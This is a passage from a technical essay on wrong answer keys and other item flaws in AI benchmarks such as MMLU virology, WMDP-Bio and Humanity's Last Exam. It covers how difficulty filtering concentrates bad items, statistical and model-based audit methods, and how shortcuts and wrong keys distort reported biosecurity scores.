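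Copying caused other flaws elsewhere in MMLU. In college chemistry, when a question ran over several lines, part of it sometimes became option A and the real option D disappeared. Some exam questions originally had five options, and cutting them to four removed the correct one. In astronomy, 10¹⁶ became 1016. Wrong keys also have other causes. Some in formal logic were already wrong on the source website, and later checks of Humanity's Last Exam found that experts also make mistakes when they write new questions.

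Copying errors are easier to fix than most other errors, since the source still has the right answer. They are also easy to miss, because checking the original quiz would not reveal them. Finding them requires checking the final file, after all conversion and shuffling.

### From 57% to 93%

Someone who knew all the virology would score at most about 64%, because they would be marked wrong on the 33 items with a wrong key and could only guess at the 4 with no correct answer. Strong models therefore looked mediocre. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, scored 57% on all 100 items and 93% on the 43 sound ones, rising from 16th place to a tie for first.

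Subtracting one count from the other gives the number of flawed items on which each model chose the keyed answer. The figures for the other four models come from the first version of the paper.

| Model | Correct out of 100 | Correct on the 43 sound items | Matches with the key on the 57 flawed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57 | 40 | 17 |
| Palmyra X v3 | 56 | 40 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 39 | 17 |
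| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55 | 36 | 19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 54 | 38 | 16 |

On the flawed items, the models did little better than blind guessing, which would give about 14 matches. The errors also narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the five models, from 9 points on the sound items to at most 3 points on the full sample. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the fewest correct answers on the sound items and the most matches on the flawed ones.

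The change in rank is less reliable than the change in score. With only 43 sound items, one answer is worth 2.3 points, and Llama's 93% has a standard error of about 4 points. Several of these models could change places on another sample, but the rise of 36 points is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

### When a model agrees with a wrong key

A model that knows the subject should match wrong keys less often than blind guessing, which would match about a quarter of them. If a model matches far more than a quarter, it may have memorised the keys, since MMLU has been public for years and copies could easily have ended up in training data.

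Gema and colleagues compared accuracy on sound and flawed items in the seven subjects with the most errors. Accuracy was generally lower on the flawed items, but in professional law and formal logic it was sometimes similar or higher. They suggest that these exceptions may be evidence of memorisation, on the grounds that a model should not be able to get a flawed item right.

That argument is too strong for law and formal logic. Of the 18 flawed law items, 11 have more than one correct answer and only 2 have a wrong key. Of the 13 flawed formal logic items, 9 have more than one correct answer and 1 has a wrong key. When an item has two correct answers, a model that knows the subject can pick the keyed one by chance, so high accuracy on these items is weak evidence of memorisation.

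The virology questions would make a better test. Blind guessing would match the wrong key on about 8 of the 33 miskeyed items, and 14 or more matches would be unlikely by chance. If the wrong keys came from copying errors, other explanations for the matches would also be weak. When an expert writes an item with a mistaken key, a model may choose the same option because it reproduces the misconception or because the expert worded that option more carefully than the distractors. A copying error marks an arbitrary option as correct, so any cue in the wording should still favour the real answer.

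The totals in the table show that none of these five models had memorised every key, since such a model would match all 57, but some may have memorised a few. Llama could have made its 17 matches without memorising any keys, because up to 20 of the flawed items are merely unclear or have several correct answers, and all 17 could have come from those. A model with a low match rate may still have seen the questions, because it could have learned them from the textbook's website, where the answers are right.

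### Checking what unlearning leaves behind

Expert-written virology tests such as the VCT have largely replaced the MMLU questions as measures of hazardous knowledge. Reflection AI also used the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory work with viruses such as influenza and coronaviruses. Unlearning researchers use the MMLU questions to check whether a method that removes knowledge of hazardous biology leaves knowledge of ordinary virology intact.

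Li and colleagues used them this way in the first version of the WMDP paper, with an unlearning method called CUT. They compared virology with college biology, which is a little further from the hazardous material.

| Model | College biology, before and after | Virology, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.3% → 64.6% | 52.4% → 22.9% |
| Yi-34B | 88.2% → 81.9% | 56.6% → 27.7% |
| GPT-4 (no unlearning) | 93.9% | 58.2% |

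"The WMDP Benchmark" concludes that CUT removes too much, because it also removed knowledge of introductory virology. The paper includes GPT-4 as an upper bound, and its score of 58.2% on the MMLU virology questions suggests that it is weak in the subject. In the MMLU-Redux sample, however, GPT-4 scored 56% on all the items and 88% on the items without errors, so most of that apparent weakness came from flaws in the test.

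A simple model shows what the wrong keys do to the comparison. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, and a share *w* of the keys are wrong. It gains the mark on a known answer only if the key is right, so its expected score is

*k*(1 − *w*) + 0.25(1 − *k*) = 0.25 + *k*(0.75 − *w*).

Each additional percentage point of knowledge raises the score by 0.75 points if all the keys are correct, but by only 0.38 points if 37% of them are wrong. These figures are rough because they treat the unclear items as sound. By this estimate, Zephyr-7B knew about 72% of the virology answers before unlearning and none afterwards. With correct keys, its score would have fallen from about 79% to 25%.

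Li and colleagues' conclusion therefore still holds, and the damage was probably worse than their figures suggest. Smaller losses are harder to detect. If unlearning made a model lose a tenth of the virology answers, its score would drop by less than 4 points, about one standard error on 166 questions, so the method could still appear to have left virology intact.

Other researchers use different checks. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on another unlearning method, pools all 57 subjects. Virology makes up about 1.2% of the questions, so even a collapse like Zephyr-7B's would lower the pooled score by only a third of a point. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) counts virology as one of ten biology subjects, which dilutes the effect of both the wrong keys and any damage specific to virology. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) instead uses college biology, which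 has far more reliable keys, but Zephyr-7B's scores on it barely showed the damage.

EvalScope's *MMLU-Redux* is a ready-to-run version of the test with corrected answers. Keeping only the sound virology items would leave 43, too few to detect anything but a large drop in accuracy. Correcting the 33 wrong keys and keeping those items too would raise the number to 76.

Newer papers create questions close to the hazardous topics. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) has a language model write harmless questions about terms on the boundary between general biology and expert virology. *RippleBench* (2025) contains 352,961 questions at increasing distances from the topics in WMDP-Bio, so it can show how far the damage from unlearning spreads. Nobody could check that many keys by hand, but the tested model was consistently accurate before unlearning, which would be very unlikely if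 a third of the keys were wrong.

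## Wrong answer keys in the biology and chemistry questions of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, and the mistakes experts made in writing them are well documented. The Center for AI Safety, which also runs WMDP, organised the exam with Scale AI, a data company. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked HLE's text-only biology and chemistry questions and found that 29% of them (plus or minus 3.7 points) had answers that conflicted with published research.

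HLE is a general test of expert knowledge, not a hazard-proxy test, and its organisers banned questions about weapons of mass destruction. But like the newer hazard-proxy tests, it relies on specialists to write original questions that few other people can check. Its organisers also kept only questions that leading AI models got wrong, and questions with wrong answer keys are more likely to pass that filter than sound ones.

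### Questions that had to stump the models

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe testing each submitted question on several leading models. A short-answer question went forward only if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question only if no more than one model chose the keyed answer, since one might do so by luck. Contributors, who were rewarded from a prize pool for good questions, made about 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed. Experts then reviewed the questions that passed, but they did not have to fully verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

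This process doesn't warn contributors who are mistaken about the subject, because the rules require every model to disagree with the contributor's answer. A reviewer who has five minutes to read a confident explanation may also miss the mistake.

### FutureHouse's count

FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's news report *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The margin of 3.7 points is about one standard error for a sample of 150 questions. If FutureHouse meant it that way, a 95% interval would run from roughly 22% to 36%. Either way, the margin covers only sampling error, not mistakes by the people or software judging the questions.

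FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold. *Eigen-Agent* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used its 149 questions to test a system of cooperating AI agents. The system scored 48.3%, and the best rival system scored 34.9%. With so few questions, each score has a standard error of about 4 points. Vetting against the literature probably also favours questions whose answers can be looked up, which would help these agents, since they search the web.

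### 29%, 25% or 18%

HLE's organisers replied in a revised version of their paper. They prefer the term "expert disagreement", and estimate it at 15.4% for HLE as a whole and 18% for a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. Their usual rule does not count a question as disputed if only one expert dissents. When they counted single dissents, the rate for the biology, chemistry and health set rose to 25%.

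The 25% figure is compatible with FutureHouse's 29%, given the margin of error, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 18% and 29%. Much of the gap therefore seems to depend on how many reviewers must object before a question is flagged. Neither rule is clearly right. If three reviewers each wrongly and independently objected to 5% of sound questions, a rule that counts any single objection would flag 14% of the sound questions. But in a narrow field, only one reviewer may know enough to spot a mistake, and a rule that requires more than one objection would then miss it.

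Reviewers often disagree about whether a question is at fault. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics PhD students judged whether each failure by a model was due to the benchmark, the grader or the model itself. Two students reviewed each of 84 HLE physics questions and disagreed on 24 (29%).

### When a paper and a key disagree

Phan and colleagues also argue that a conflict with the literature doesn't prove that a key is wrong. For example, an invented short-answer item might ask at what temperature baker's yeast grows fastest, with 30 °C as the key. Someone searching the literature could find a paper that reports a higher temperature for another strain or growth medium. Both the paper and the key can be correct. The stem is at fault because it doesn't specify the strain or the medium, so the item needs a clearer question rather than a new key.

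A paper may also be mistaken or out of date, or the checker may apply it to a question it doesn't answer. General knowledge can mislead a checker too. People introduced snakeflies, a group of insects, to New Zealand in the late 19th or early 20th century, but the insects failed to establish themselves. A checker who knows only that snakeflies do not live in New Zealand might reject a question about what they ate there.

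A literature check can also miss flaws. Tang and colleagues reproduce a question about the easiest way to identify pollinators and count the flowers they feed on in 500,000 camera-trap images. The answer is to do it by hand, which would take 410 hours, because the image classifiers among the options can't do both jobs. A reader could reasonably dispute what "easiest" means, but no paper is likely to contradict the answer.

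FutureHouse's headline, which called about 30% of the answers "likely wrong", therefore claimed more than its finding of conflict supports. Some of the 29% probably have ambiguous questions or defensible keys, and FutureHouse probably missed some wrong keys.

### Alibaba's corrected version

The organisers announced HLE-Rolling, a version that they intend to keep updating. Separately, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba revised the full set of questions in *HLE-Verified*. Experts checked all 2,500 questions, and AI models attempted each one eight times to provide further evidence. The team approved 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. These numbers are not error rates, because some corrections changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, and "uncertain" can mean that the team lacked the right specialist.

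Their figures for biology and medicine allow a rough comparison with FutureHouse's. Of the questions in these subjects that did not pass the first check, 38.2% had an invalid answer. If the subjects passed at the overall rate of 27%, about 28% of all their questions had an invalid answer. The same calculation gives at most 24% for chemistry. Both estimates assume a pass rate, but they make it less likely that FutureHouse's result came mainly from its reliance on published papers.

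Some of the mistakes were basic. One question described a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the muscles that move the eye. The answer key listed the site of damage as the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to the midbrain, where the nerve originates.

On text-only items whose question or answer was corrected, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. Across models, biology and medicine had some of the largest gains. Part of this increase may be circular, because AI models proposed some of the corrections and the new keys may lean towards answers that models tend to give, although experts made the final decisions.

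### How selecting hard questions concentrates wrong keys

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 items and 5% of them have wrong keys. A model's answer matches the key on 80% of the sound items but on only 5% of the wrongly keyed ones, because a model that knows the subject usually gives the correct answer. The model then fails 190 of the 950 sound items and 47.5 of the 50 wrongly keyed ones. If the organisers keep only the 237.5 items it fails, the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 20%.

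In general, if a share *e* of the items have wrong keys, and the model matches the key on a share *a* of the sound items and *b* of the wrongly keyed ones, the share of wrong keys among the survivors is

*e*(1 − *b*) / [*e*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)].

The result depends heavily on how good the model is. The table keeps *e* and *b* at 5% and changes only *a*.

| Sound items the model gets right | Survivors out of 1,000 | Survivors with a wrong key |
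|---|---|---|
| 60% | 428 | 11% |
| 80% | 238 | 20% |
| 90% | 143 | 33% |
| 95% | 95 | 50% |
| 99% | 57 | 83% |

Filtering questions with a better model removes more of the sound ones but hardly any of the wrongly keyed ones. As models improve, the same selection rule therefore leaves a larger share of questions with wrong keys.

HLE's contributors need not have been careless for the exam to end up with so many wrong keys. About 19% of attempts to submit a question passed the screening against AI models. If every wrongly keyed attempt passed, and reviewers then discarded sound and wrongly keyed questions at the same rate, wrong keys in only 5.4% of attempts would produce FutureHouse's 29%, and 3.3% would produce the organisers' 18%. This calculation is rough because it pools all subjects, contributors may have tried several versions of one question, and reviewers must have caught some mistakes.

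In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured the effect in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images, so Guo could select the images that models misclassified and count how many had wrong labels. The labels were wrong for 11.1% of the whole set, 28% of the images that one older model, ResNet-50, misclassified, and 61% of those that all 66 models in the main group misclassified. Only 11% of that last group were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what a builder of hard tests would want.

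Adding models makes selection stricter, but less so than if the models failed independently. In the 1,000-item example, three independent models would raise the share of wrong keys to 85%. Real models fail many of the same items, so more items with correct keys remain. Guo's percentages may not apply to exam questions, but the mechanism does not depend on pictures.

### Do hazard-proxy tests select for difficulty?

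WMDP-Bio does not seem to have gone through a strict filter of this kind. Zephyr-7B, a small model, got 63.7% of the questions right in 2024, which would be surprising if the set contained only questions that strong models had failed.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes an OpenAI test of laboratory troubleshooting that was also selected in another way. Experts with PhDs wrote more than 100 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that no one could find online, with three questions on each. The experts checked each other's work, and the team then kept the 52 procedures it judged to be of high quality. Selecting by quality does not favour wrong keys the way selecting by model failure does. But a literature search would be of limited use for checking these questions, because the procedures are unpublished.

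A test can also be hard because its writers chose specialised topics. Virologists scored only about 21% on the text-only questions of the VCT, but we can't tell from that score whether the test's makers dropped items that models or non-specialists had answered correctly. Anyone using a very hard test should check whether its items were filtered this way, because filtering changes how many wrong keys to expect.

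Selection can also happen after publication. In a mild example, O'Brien and colleagues created WMDP-Bio Robust by removing the 405 questions that three models had all answered correctly from the options alone. Three models would rarely all pick the same wrongly keyed answer, so nearly all the wrongly keyed questions probably stayed. Cutting the set from 1,273 questions to 868 would therefore have raised their share by a factor of at most about 1.5. If 3% of the original keys were wrong, up to 4.4% of the remaining ones would be.

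The risk is much greater for a test on which models score around 95%. Removing the questions they answer correctly would leave a short, difficult set in which, under the table's assumptions, half the answer keys are wrong, even though the set would look useful for distinguishing the best models.

### A second expert who answers first

The best protection is to have a second expert answer each item without seeing the key. In the 1,000-item example, 190 sound items and 47.5 wrongly keyed ones remained after the model screening. Suppose the second expert's answers match the key on 70% of the sound items and 5% of the wrongly keyed ones. Keeping only the matches leaves 133 sound items and about 2 wrongly keyed ones, so the share of wrong keys falls from 20% to under 2%.

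If the second expert instead saw the key first, and approved 95% of the correctly keyed items and half of the wrongly keyed ones, nearly 12% of the approved items would still have wrong keys.

The second expert in this example, answering independently, also misses 57 sound items, probably including some of the hardest, and discarding those items would make the test easier. When the answers differ, it is better for the writer and the second expert to compare their reasoning, and to bring in a third person if they can't agree. Even then, two experts trained in the same tradition may share a misconception, and a very narrow field may have no second expert.

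Experts have already answered the questions in some hazard-proxy tests to provide a human baseline. OpenAI had 12 independent PhD experts answer one question about each of its 52 procedures. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* compares models with the median expert on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, a set of 200 multiple-response questions from SecureBio. Test makers could also use these answers to check the answer keys, with little extra work.

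Some evidence from image datasets suggests that human checks after a difficulty filter reduce labeling errors. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified and that people then selected as clear. Guo audited the set and found wrong labels on about 10% of the images, no more than in ImageNet itself. When Guo applied the same filter to ImageNet without the human step, 24.1% of the images it kept had wrong labels. The two sets contain different pictures, so the human step may not account for the whole difference.

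Test makers should also measure the error rate after the filter rather than before it. If careful reviewers left only 1% of keys wrong, the share would rise to 4.6% after filtering with the model that gets 80% of sound items right.

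## Finding bad items after testing

Once models have taken a test, their answers can help experts decide which items to recheck. An item that nearly every model gets wrong may be very hard, or it may have a wrong key. *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) used the answers of 21 models in this way to choose which of its 380 multiple-choice questions on bioengineering to send back to experts.

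### Forty items out of 380

Twenty-two research groups contributed to the benchmark. The head of each group reviewed that group's items, and a central team then checked them for clarity, duplicates and correct answer keys. Experts from other groups looked at items only after the models had been tested.

For that later check, Ye and colleagues picked the 20 items that the fewest models had answered correctly and 20 that all 21 models had answered correctly. Only 18 items had two or fewer correct answers, so they took the other two from the ten items that three models had answered correctly. For the second group, they took the first 20, by question number, of the 31 items that all the models had answered correctly. The questions were numbered in alphabetical order of laboratory, so these 20 were not a random sample.

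Experts from 17 groups received the 40 items in one shuffled list, without being told how the models had done. They voted to keep, revise or remove each item in their own field, casting 231 votes in total, between 2 and 12 per item.

The team used the votes in two stages to decide what to do with each item. It first settled items that had votes from at least three experts, at least two-thirds of whom agreed on whether the item needed changing. It sent items that needed changing for revision unless more experts had voted to remove them than to revise them. The team then applied fixed rules to the rest, keeping items with fewer than three votes if nobody had objected and sending items for revision if the panel was split.

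| Items | Kept | For revision | Removed | Share of votes to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 that the fewest models got right | 4 | 14 | 2 | 36% |
| 20 that every model got right | 15 | 5 | 0 | 78% |

The difference between the two groups is statistically significant (p = 0.0012). Reviewers attributed many of the failures to ambiguous wording, unclear superlatives such as "least important", and items having more than one defensible answer, rather than to the depth of knowledge required.

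Ye and colleagues removed two items, withheld 19 for revision and recalculated every score on the other 359. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 90% on those, or about 323 correct answers. Of the 21 excluded items, it had correctly answered the five easy ones. If it had failed all 16 hard ones, its score on the full 380 would have been 86%. Excluding items automatically raises scores somewhat when auditors look for bad items among those that models failed.

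The reviewers belonged to the consortium that wrote the questions, and they may have known who wrote which item. If a reviewer sent back an answer without a comment, the team also counted it as a vote to keep the item, and the rule as described makes no exception for answers that disagreed with the key.

Nobody rechecked the other 340 items. The experts wanted changes to a quarter of the 20 rechecked items that every model had answered correctly, so agreement between the models and the key did not guarantee a well-written item. At that rate, about 85 of the unchecked items would need revision, but a sample of 20 is too small for a reliable estimate.

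### Items that strong models fail

Counting failures cannot separate hard items from faulty ones. Item-response theory, which exam designers use to analyse human test results, also considers who fails. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b*, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer rises with ability:

P(correct) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)).

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and *a* determines how steeply it rises. A wrong key reverses the slope, because strong models pick the correct answer and are marked wrong, while weak ones guess. The table gives invented figures for how often models of different strengths would match the key.

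| Item | Weak models | Middling models | Strong models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and easy | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| Sound and hard | 25% | 30% | 60% |
| Wrong key | 25% | 12% | 3% |
| Sound, with a distractor that tempts strong models | 25% | 12% | 3% |

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for such reversed slopes in the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items. The items came from three factual benchmarks and from four that ask which of several responses is best. They added a floor *c* and a ceiling *d* to the curve:

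P(correct) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) σ(*a*(θ − *b*)).

They estimated the models' abilities from items that behaved normally, then fitted each item twice, once assuming that a strong enough model would always match the answer key (a ceiling of 1) and once assuming that it never would (a ceiling of 0). They flagged an item if a ceiling of 0 explained the answers better.

Excluding items with no clear best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong keys. The method flagged 874 items, of which 81% had wrong keys or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the roughly 18,300 unflagged items. That 3% is about 550 items, so the method probably missed around four in ten of the bad items.

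These figures depend on verdicts from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that evaluated other strong models' arguments. If strong models shared a mistake, flagging a sound item could be counted as correct. Land and Bikel also assumed that all the answer keys in GPQA Diamond were right, because checking those expert-written science questions requires specialist knowledge. They therefore did not test the method's precision on the questions most like those in a hazard-proxy test.

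The method also needs many models. Among the 100 most suspicious items, 98% had wrong keys with the full panel, 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven. The method cannot assess an item on which all models give the same answer, because there is no slope to measure. Land and Bikel handled those items separately.

It also cannot tell the last two rows of the table apart. Soda bread, for example, rises without yeast. An item about it could look wrongly keyed if strong models answered as if it were about ordinary bread while weak ones guessed. Land and Bikel therefore send flagged items for review instead of changing the keys automatically.

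Land and Bikel's list also helped identify a model that may have learned from data that overlapped with the benchmarks. On the benchmarks that compare responses, the choices of Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to score other models' responses, matched 78% of the suspect keys, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel could not inspect its training data to check for overlap.

### Items that do not move with the rest

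A related method, from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), compares items with one another. Reporting a benchmark as one average score makes sense only if all its items measure the same ability. If they do, a model's chance of success on every item rises with that ability. Models that succeed on one item should then tend to succeed on the others, and no two items should be negatively correlated. An item that breaks this pattern may be faulty, or it may measure something else.

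The researchers calculated each item's average correlation with all the others and gave reviewers the 50 most suspicious items from each of nine benchmarks. The highest share with real flaws on any benchmark was 42 of 50 (84%). The flaws included wrong keys, ambiguous questions and faults in the scoring software, so the 84% is not a rate of wrong keys. In one case, the software rejected "$7.00" because the reference answer was "7". One of the wrong keys, in MMLU's clinical knowledge questions, had blood lactate falling during intense exercise.

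Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training add little new information. They also tried three statistics on a mathematics benchmark with 88 known bad items. Each statistic missed some of the bad items and flagged a different set.

In a hazard-proxy test, this kind of screening could flag sound items as having wrong keys if strong models refuse the most sensitive items while weaker models answer them. Auditors can reduce this problem by counting refusals as missing answers rather than wrong ones.

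### Replacing the distractors with cities

Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, used only three small models. They measured each model's confidence in its first choice and how it spread the remaining probability over the other options. These measures describe a benchmark as a whole, but the models hardly agreed on them for individual items. To find suspect items, Song and Park therefore replaced the distractors with the names of unrelated cities, which should make the key obvious, and flagged items that models still got wrong.

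Only 30 of the 4,000 items tested, from four benchmarks, fell into this group. The cities caused the failure in 21 cases. Fifteen of those questions asked for an exception, as in "Which of these is not a fruit?", where any city is a correct answer. The remaining nine of the 30 items had possible faults, including three wrong keys.

MMLU-Redux, the corrected version of MMLU, has expert labels for 373 of the items, nine of which are marked as flawed. The city test found two of the nine (22%) and raised no false alarms. Adding a language model that looked for unclear questions and options increased the total to four (44%) but also produced seven false alarms. With only nine known flawed items, the combined method's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

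This test is also poorly suited to finding wrong keys. The yeast item, for example, has oxygen as its key, but the right answer is carbon dioxide. Replacing carbon dioxide and the other distractors with cities leaves oxygen as the only gas, so even a model that would answer the original item correctly will pick oxygen.

Audits that alter items can also fail without anyone noticing. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found that one of their edits, a change to the option labels, never reached the scoring program on two benchmarks. If they had missed this, they could have concluded that the change made no difference to the models.

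### Checking items against 19 rules

An audit can also examine the text of the items without test results. Besides running the shortcut test described earlier, Balepur and colleagues' tool BenchMarker has language models check each item against 19 rules that educators use. The rules fall roughly into three groups.

| Concern | Rules |
|---|---|
| Wording | Ask one focused question; state the whole problem in the stem; use clear language; avoid vague terms, irrelevant details, negative stems and gaps to fill in |
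| Choice of options | Have exactly one best answer; use plausible distractors; put numbers in order; avoid "all of the above", "none of the above" and combinations such as "A and B" |
| Giveaways | Match the options in grammar and length; do not repeat words from the stem in the key; avoid absolute terms, logical clues and keys that combine parts of the distractors |

None of the rules checks whether the key is correct. The yeast item with oxygen as its key satisfies the rule requiring exactly one best answer, which is carbon dioxide, and it could satisfy the other 18 rules too. If such a tool finds no flaws, that is not evidence that the keys are right.

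Balepur and colleagues ran the tool on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. In seven of them, it flagged more than 90% of items for breaking at least two rules, which education researchers consider unacceptable. Benchmarks taken from student exams did much better than those written by crowdworkers or software.

Ten models averaged 75% accuracy on items with two or more reported rule violations and 83% on the rest. Removing those items moved some models by up to two places in the ranking, more than removing the same number of random items did. Bad writing may explain part of the accuracy gap, but the two groups of items could also differ in subject and difficulty.

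The tool also showed that repairs can introduce new faults. In GoldenSwag, the cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, the share of items with more than one correct answer fell from 18% to 4%, but the share with mismatched grammar rose from 68% to 79%. In MMLU-Pro, which added distractors written by a language model, the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct answer from 10% to 22%. For one question about a change in atomic number, the key was "zero" and the language model had added "does not change" as a distractor.

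Asking models to fix the reported faults only partly worked. When three models rewrote TruthfulQA items, the share that broke at least two rules fell from 97% to 64–68%, but 56–68% of the rewritten items had a new fault. BenchMarker's own judges identified all of these faults, so some of the new ones may be false alarms.

### When approving everything is 93% accurate

Developers of automated reviewers often report accuracy, which can mislead when most items are sound. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) gives the example of SAQUET, an earlier tool that checks the same kind of rules. SAQUET agreed with human labels on 94.13% of 5,149 decisions, each about whether one item broke one rule. People had marked a flaw in only 356 of these cases, so a tool that never reported a flaw would have been right 93.09% of the time.

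SAQUET made about 302 mistakes, whereas a tool that approved everything would have made 356. Its accuracy alone does not show how many flaws it found, because it would have been the same if SAQUET had found 54 flaws with no false alarms or all 356 with 302 false alarms. SAQUET matched the human labels on every rule for only 38% of items.

An evaluator also needs to know at least a tool's sensitivity (the share of real flaws it finds) and its precision (the share of its warnings that are correct). If 3% of the keys in WMDP-Bio were wrong, a tool that approved every item would be 97% accurate but find none of the roughly 38 errors.

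BenchMarker's judges have the same difficulty. On human-written exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human labels in 86% of decisions, while always answering "no flaw" would have agreed in 93%. The judge was still more useful because it found some flaws. On items from AI benchmarks, where the researchers had deliberately included more flawed cases, it agreed in 82% of decisions, compared with 74% for always answering "no flaw".

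Wrong keys may be especially hard for automated reviewers to find. Moore and Diana describe a study by Wu and colleagues in which GPT-4 found 12 of the 44 flaws that experts had identified in dental questions. It caught all seven duplicates but only one of six incorrect or missing answers.

### When strong models agree against the key

An auditor can also ask several strong models to answer each item and recheck the key when they agree on an option other than the keyed one. Gérard and colleagues tried this with two models on clinical pharmacology questions, and Moore and Diana report a sensitivity of 35.3% and a precision of 54.6%. The published rates correspond to 87 cases, 17 of them flawed. The models agreed against the key in 11 cases, six of which were flawed. Checking 11 cases to find six flaws is a good use of an expert's time, but the method missed the other 11 flaws. Automatically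 changing the key in every flagged case would also have introduced errors into five sound items.

Agreement between models would be stronger evidence if they made mistakes independently. Suppose 3% of keys are wrong, and each of three models rejects 80% of the wrong keys and 15% of the correct ones. If the models err independently, a key that all three reject has an 82% chance of being wrong. If they always reject the same keys, the second and third models add no information, and the chance is only 14%.

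Real models fall in between. Five independent models that were each right 85% of the time would reach 97% by majority vote. On BioEVAL, where the leading models scored about 85% to 90%, the top five together reached only 91.1%, barely more than the best model alone. Ye and colleagues think shared training data probably gives models common blind spots. Hard items would also cause shared failures, as would any wrong keys left among the 340 items that nobody rechecked. Because the overlap could have any of these causes, an expert has to check the biology to tell whether the models or the keys are wrong.

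### No published key audit of WMDP-Bio

A search found no published audit of all the answer keys in WMDP-Bio, and the project's update notes list no corrected keys. This is only weak evidence that the keys are correct, because people had used MMLU's virology questions for years before Gema and colleagues found wrong keys on a third of those they checked.

Model scores give a loose upper limit on the share of wrong answer keys. Llama 4 Maverick matched the answer key on 86.4% of WMDP-Bio items and differed from it on about 173. If it never matched a wrong key, at most 14% of the keys could be wrong. If it matched a quarter of the wrong keys, as a blind guesser would, the limit would be 18%. Neither limit would hold if the model had memorised the keys.

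An audit could begin with the items that several strong models miss, since experts would probably find the most errors per hour there. They would also need to check a random sample to estimate the error rate of the whole set, because the items that models miss are not representative. If they answered 200 random items before seeing the keys and found no wrong keys, the rate of wrong keys would probably be below 1.5%. Six wrong keys would suggest a rate of 3%, with a plausible range of about 1% to 6%.

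At WMDP's original cost of roughly $50 a question, checking 200 random items and the 173 that Maverick missed would cost less than $20,000.

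## How shortcuts and wrong keys change a reported biosecurity score

Shortcuts raise a reported score and wrong keys lower it, by amounts that depend on how much the model knows. A short calculation with assumed error rates illustrates this.

### One test with both flaws

Suppose a test-taker knows a share *k* of the answers on a four-option test. On a share *s* of the items, the options contain a shortcut that leads someone who doesn't know the answer to the key with probability *q*. A share *w* of the items have wrong keys, and the rest are sound. A test-taker who knows an answer gets the mark unless the key is wrong. One who doesn't know gets it with probability *q* on the shortcut items and guesses blindly on all the others. The expected score is

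*k*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *k*)[*qs* + 0.25(1 − *s*)].

Now let *s* be 32%, about the share of WMDP-Bio that the options-only screen removed, and let *q* be 90% and *w* 5%. The score becomes

0.95*k* + 0.458(1 − *k*) = 0.458 + 0.492*k*,

whereas on a sound test it would be 0.25 + 0.75*k*.

| Share of answers known | Sound test | Shortcuts only | Wrong keys only | Both flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 46% | 25% | 46% |
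| 0.30 | 47.5% | 62% | 46% | 61% |
| 0.60 | 70% | 78% | 67% | 75% |
| 0.80 | 85% | 89% | 81% | 85% |
| 0.95 | 96% | 97% | 91.5% | 93% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95% |

A model that can answer 30% of the questions without guessing or using shortcuts gains 13 points from the flaws, and one that can answer 95% this way loses nearly 4. At about 81%, the gain from shortcuts and the loss from wrong keys cancel, so a badly flawed test gives the same score as a sound one, about 85%.

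These rates are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that no item has both flaws, though real items may well have both. If a wrong key is also the longest option, a test-taker who picks it for its length outscores a better-informed one on that item.

The assumed 90% success rate for shortcuts is probably too high for small models. If shortcuts worked that often for Zephyr-7B, it would have scored at least about 46% on WMDP-Bio, even with no knowledge. It scored 31.2% after unlearning, which implies that shortcuts worked for it at most 44% of the time. The estimate is similar for the model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on strongly filtered text. Its score on the robust questions corresponds to knowing 13% of the answers, and if it knew the same share of answers to the 405 shortcut questions, shortcuts worked for it about 42% of the time. At that rate, a model that knows 30% of the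 answers would score about 50%, only 2 points more than on a sound test.

So the models whose scores could rise the most from shortcuts are often the worst at using them. The full 13-point gain is more likely for a large, capable model with a gap in its knowledge, for instance because its developer filtered biology out of the training data.

### Correcting for guessing

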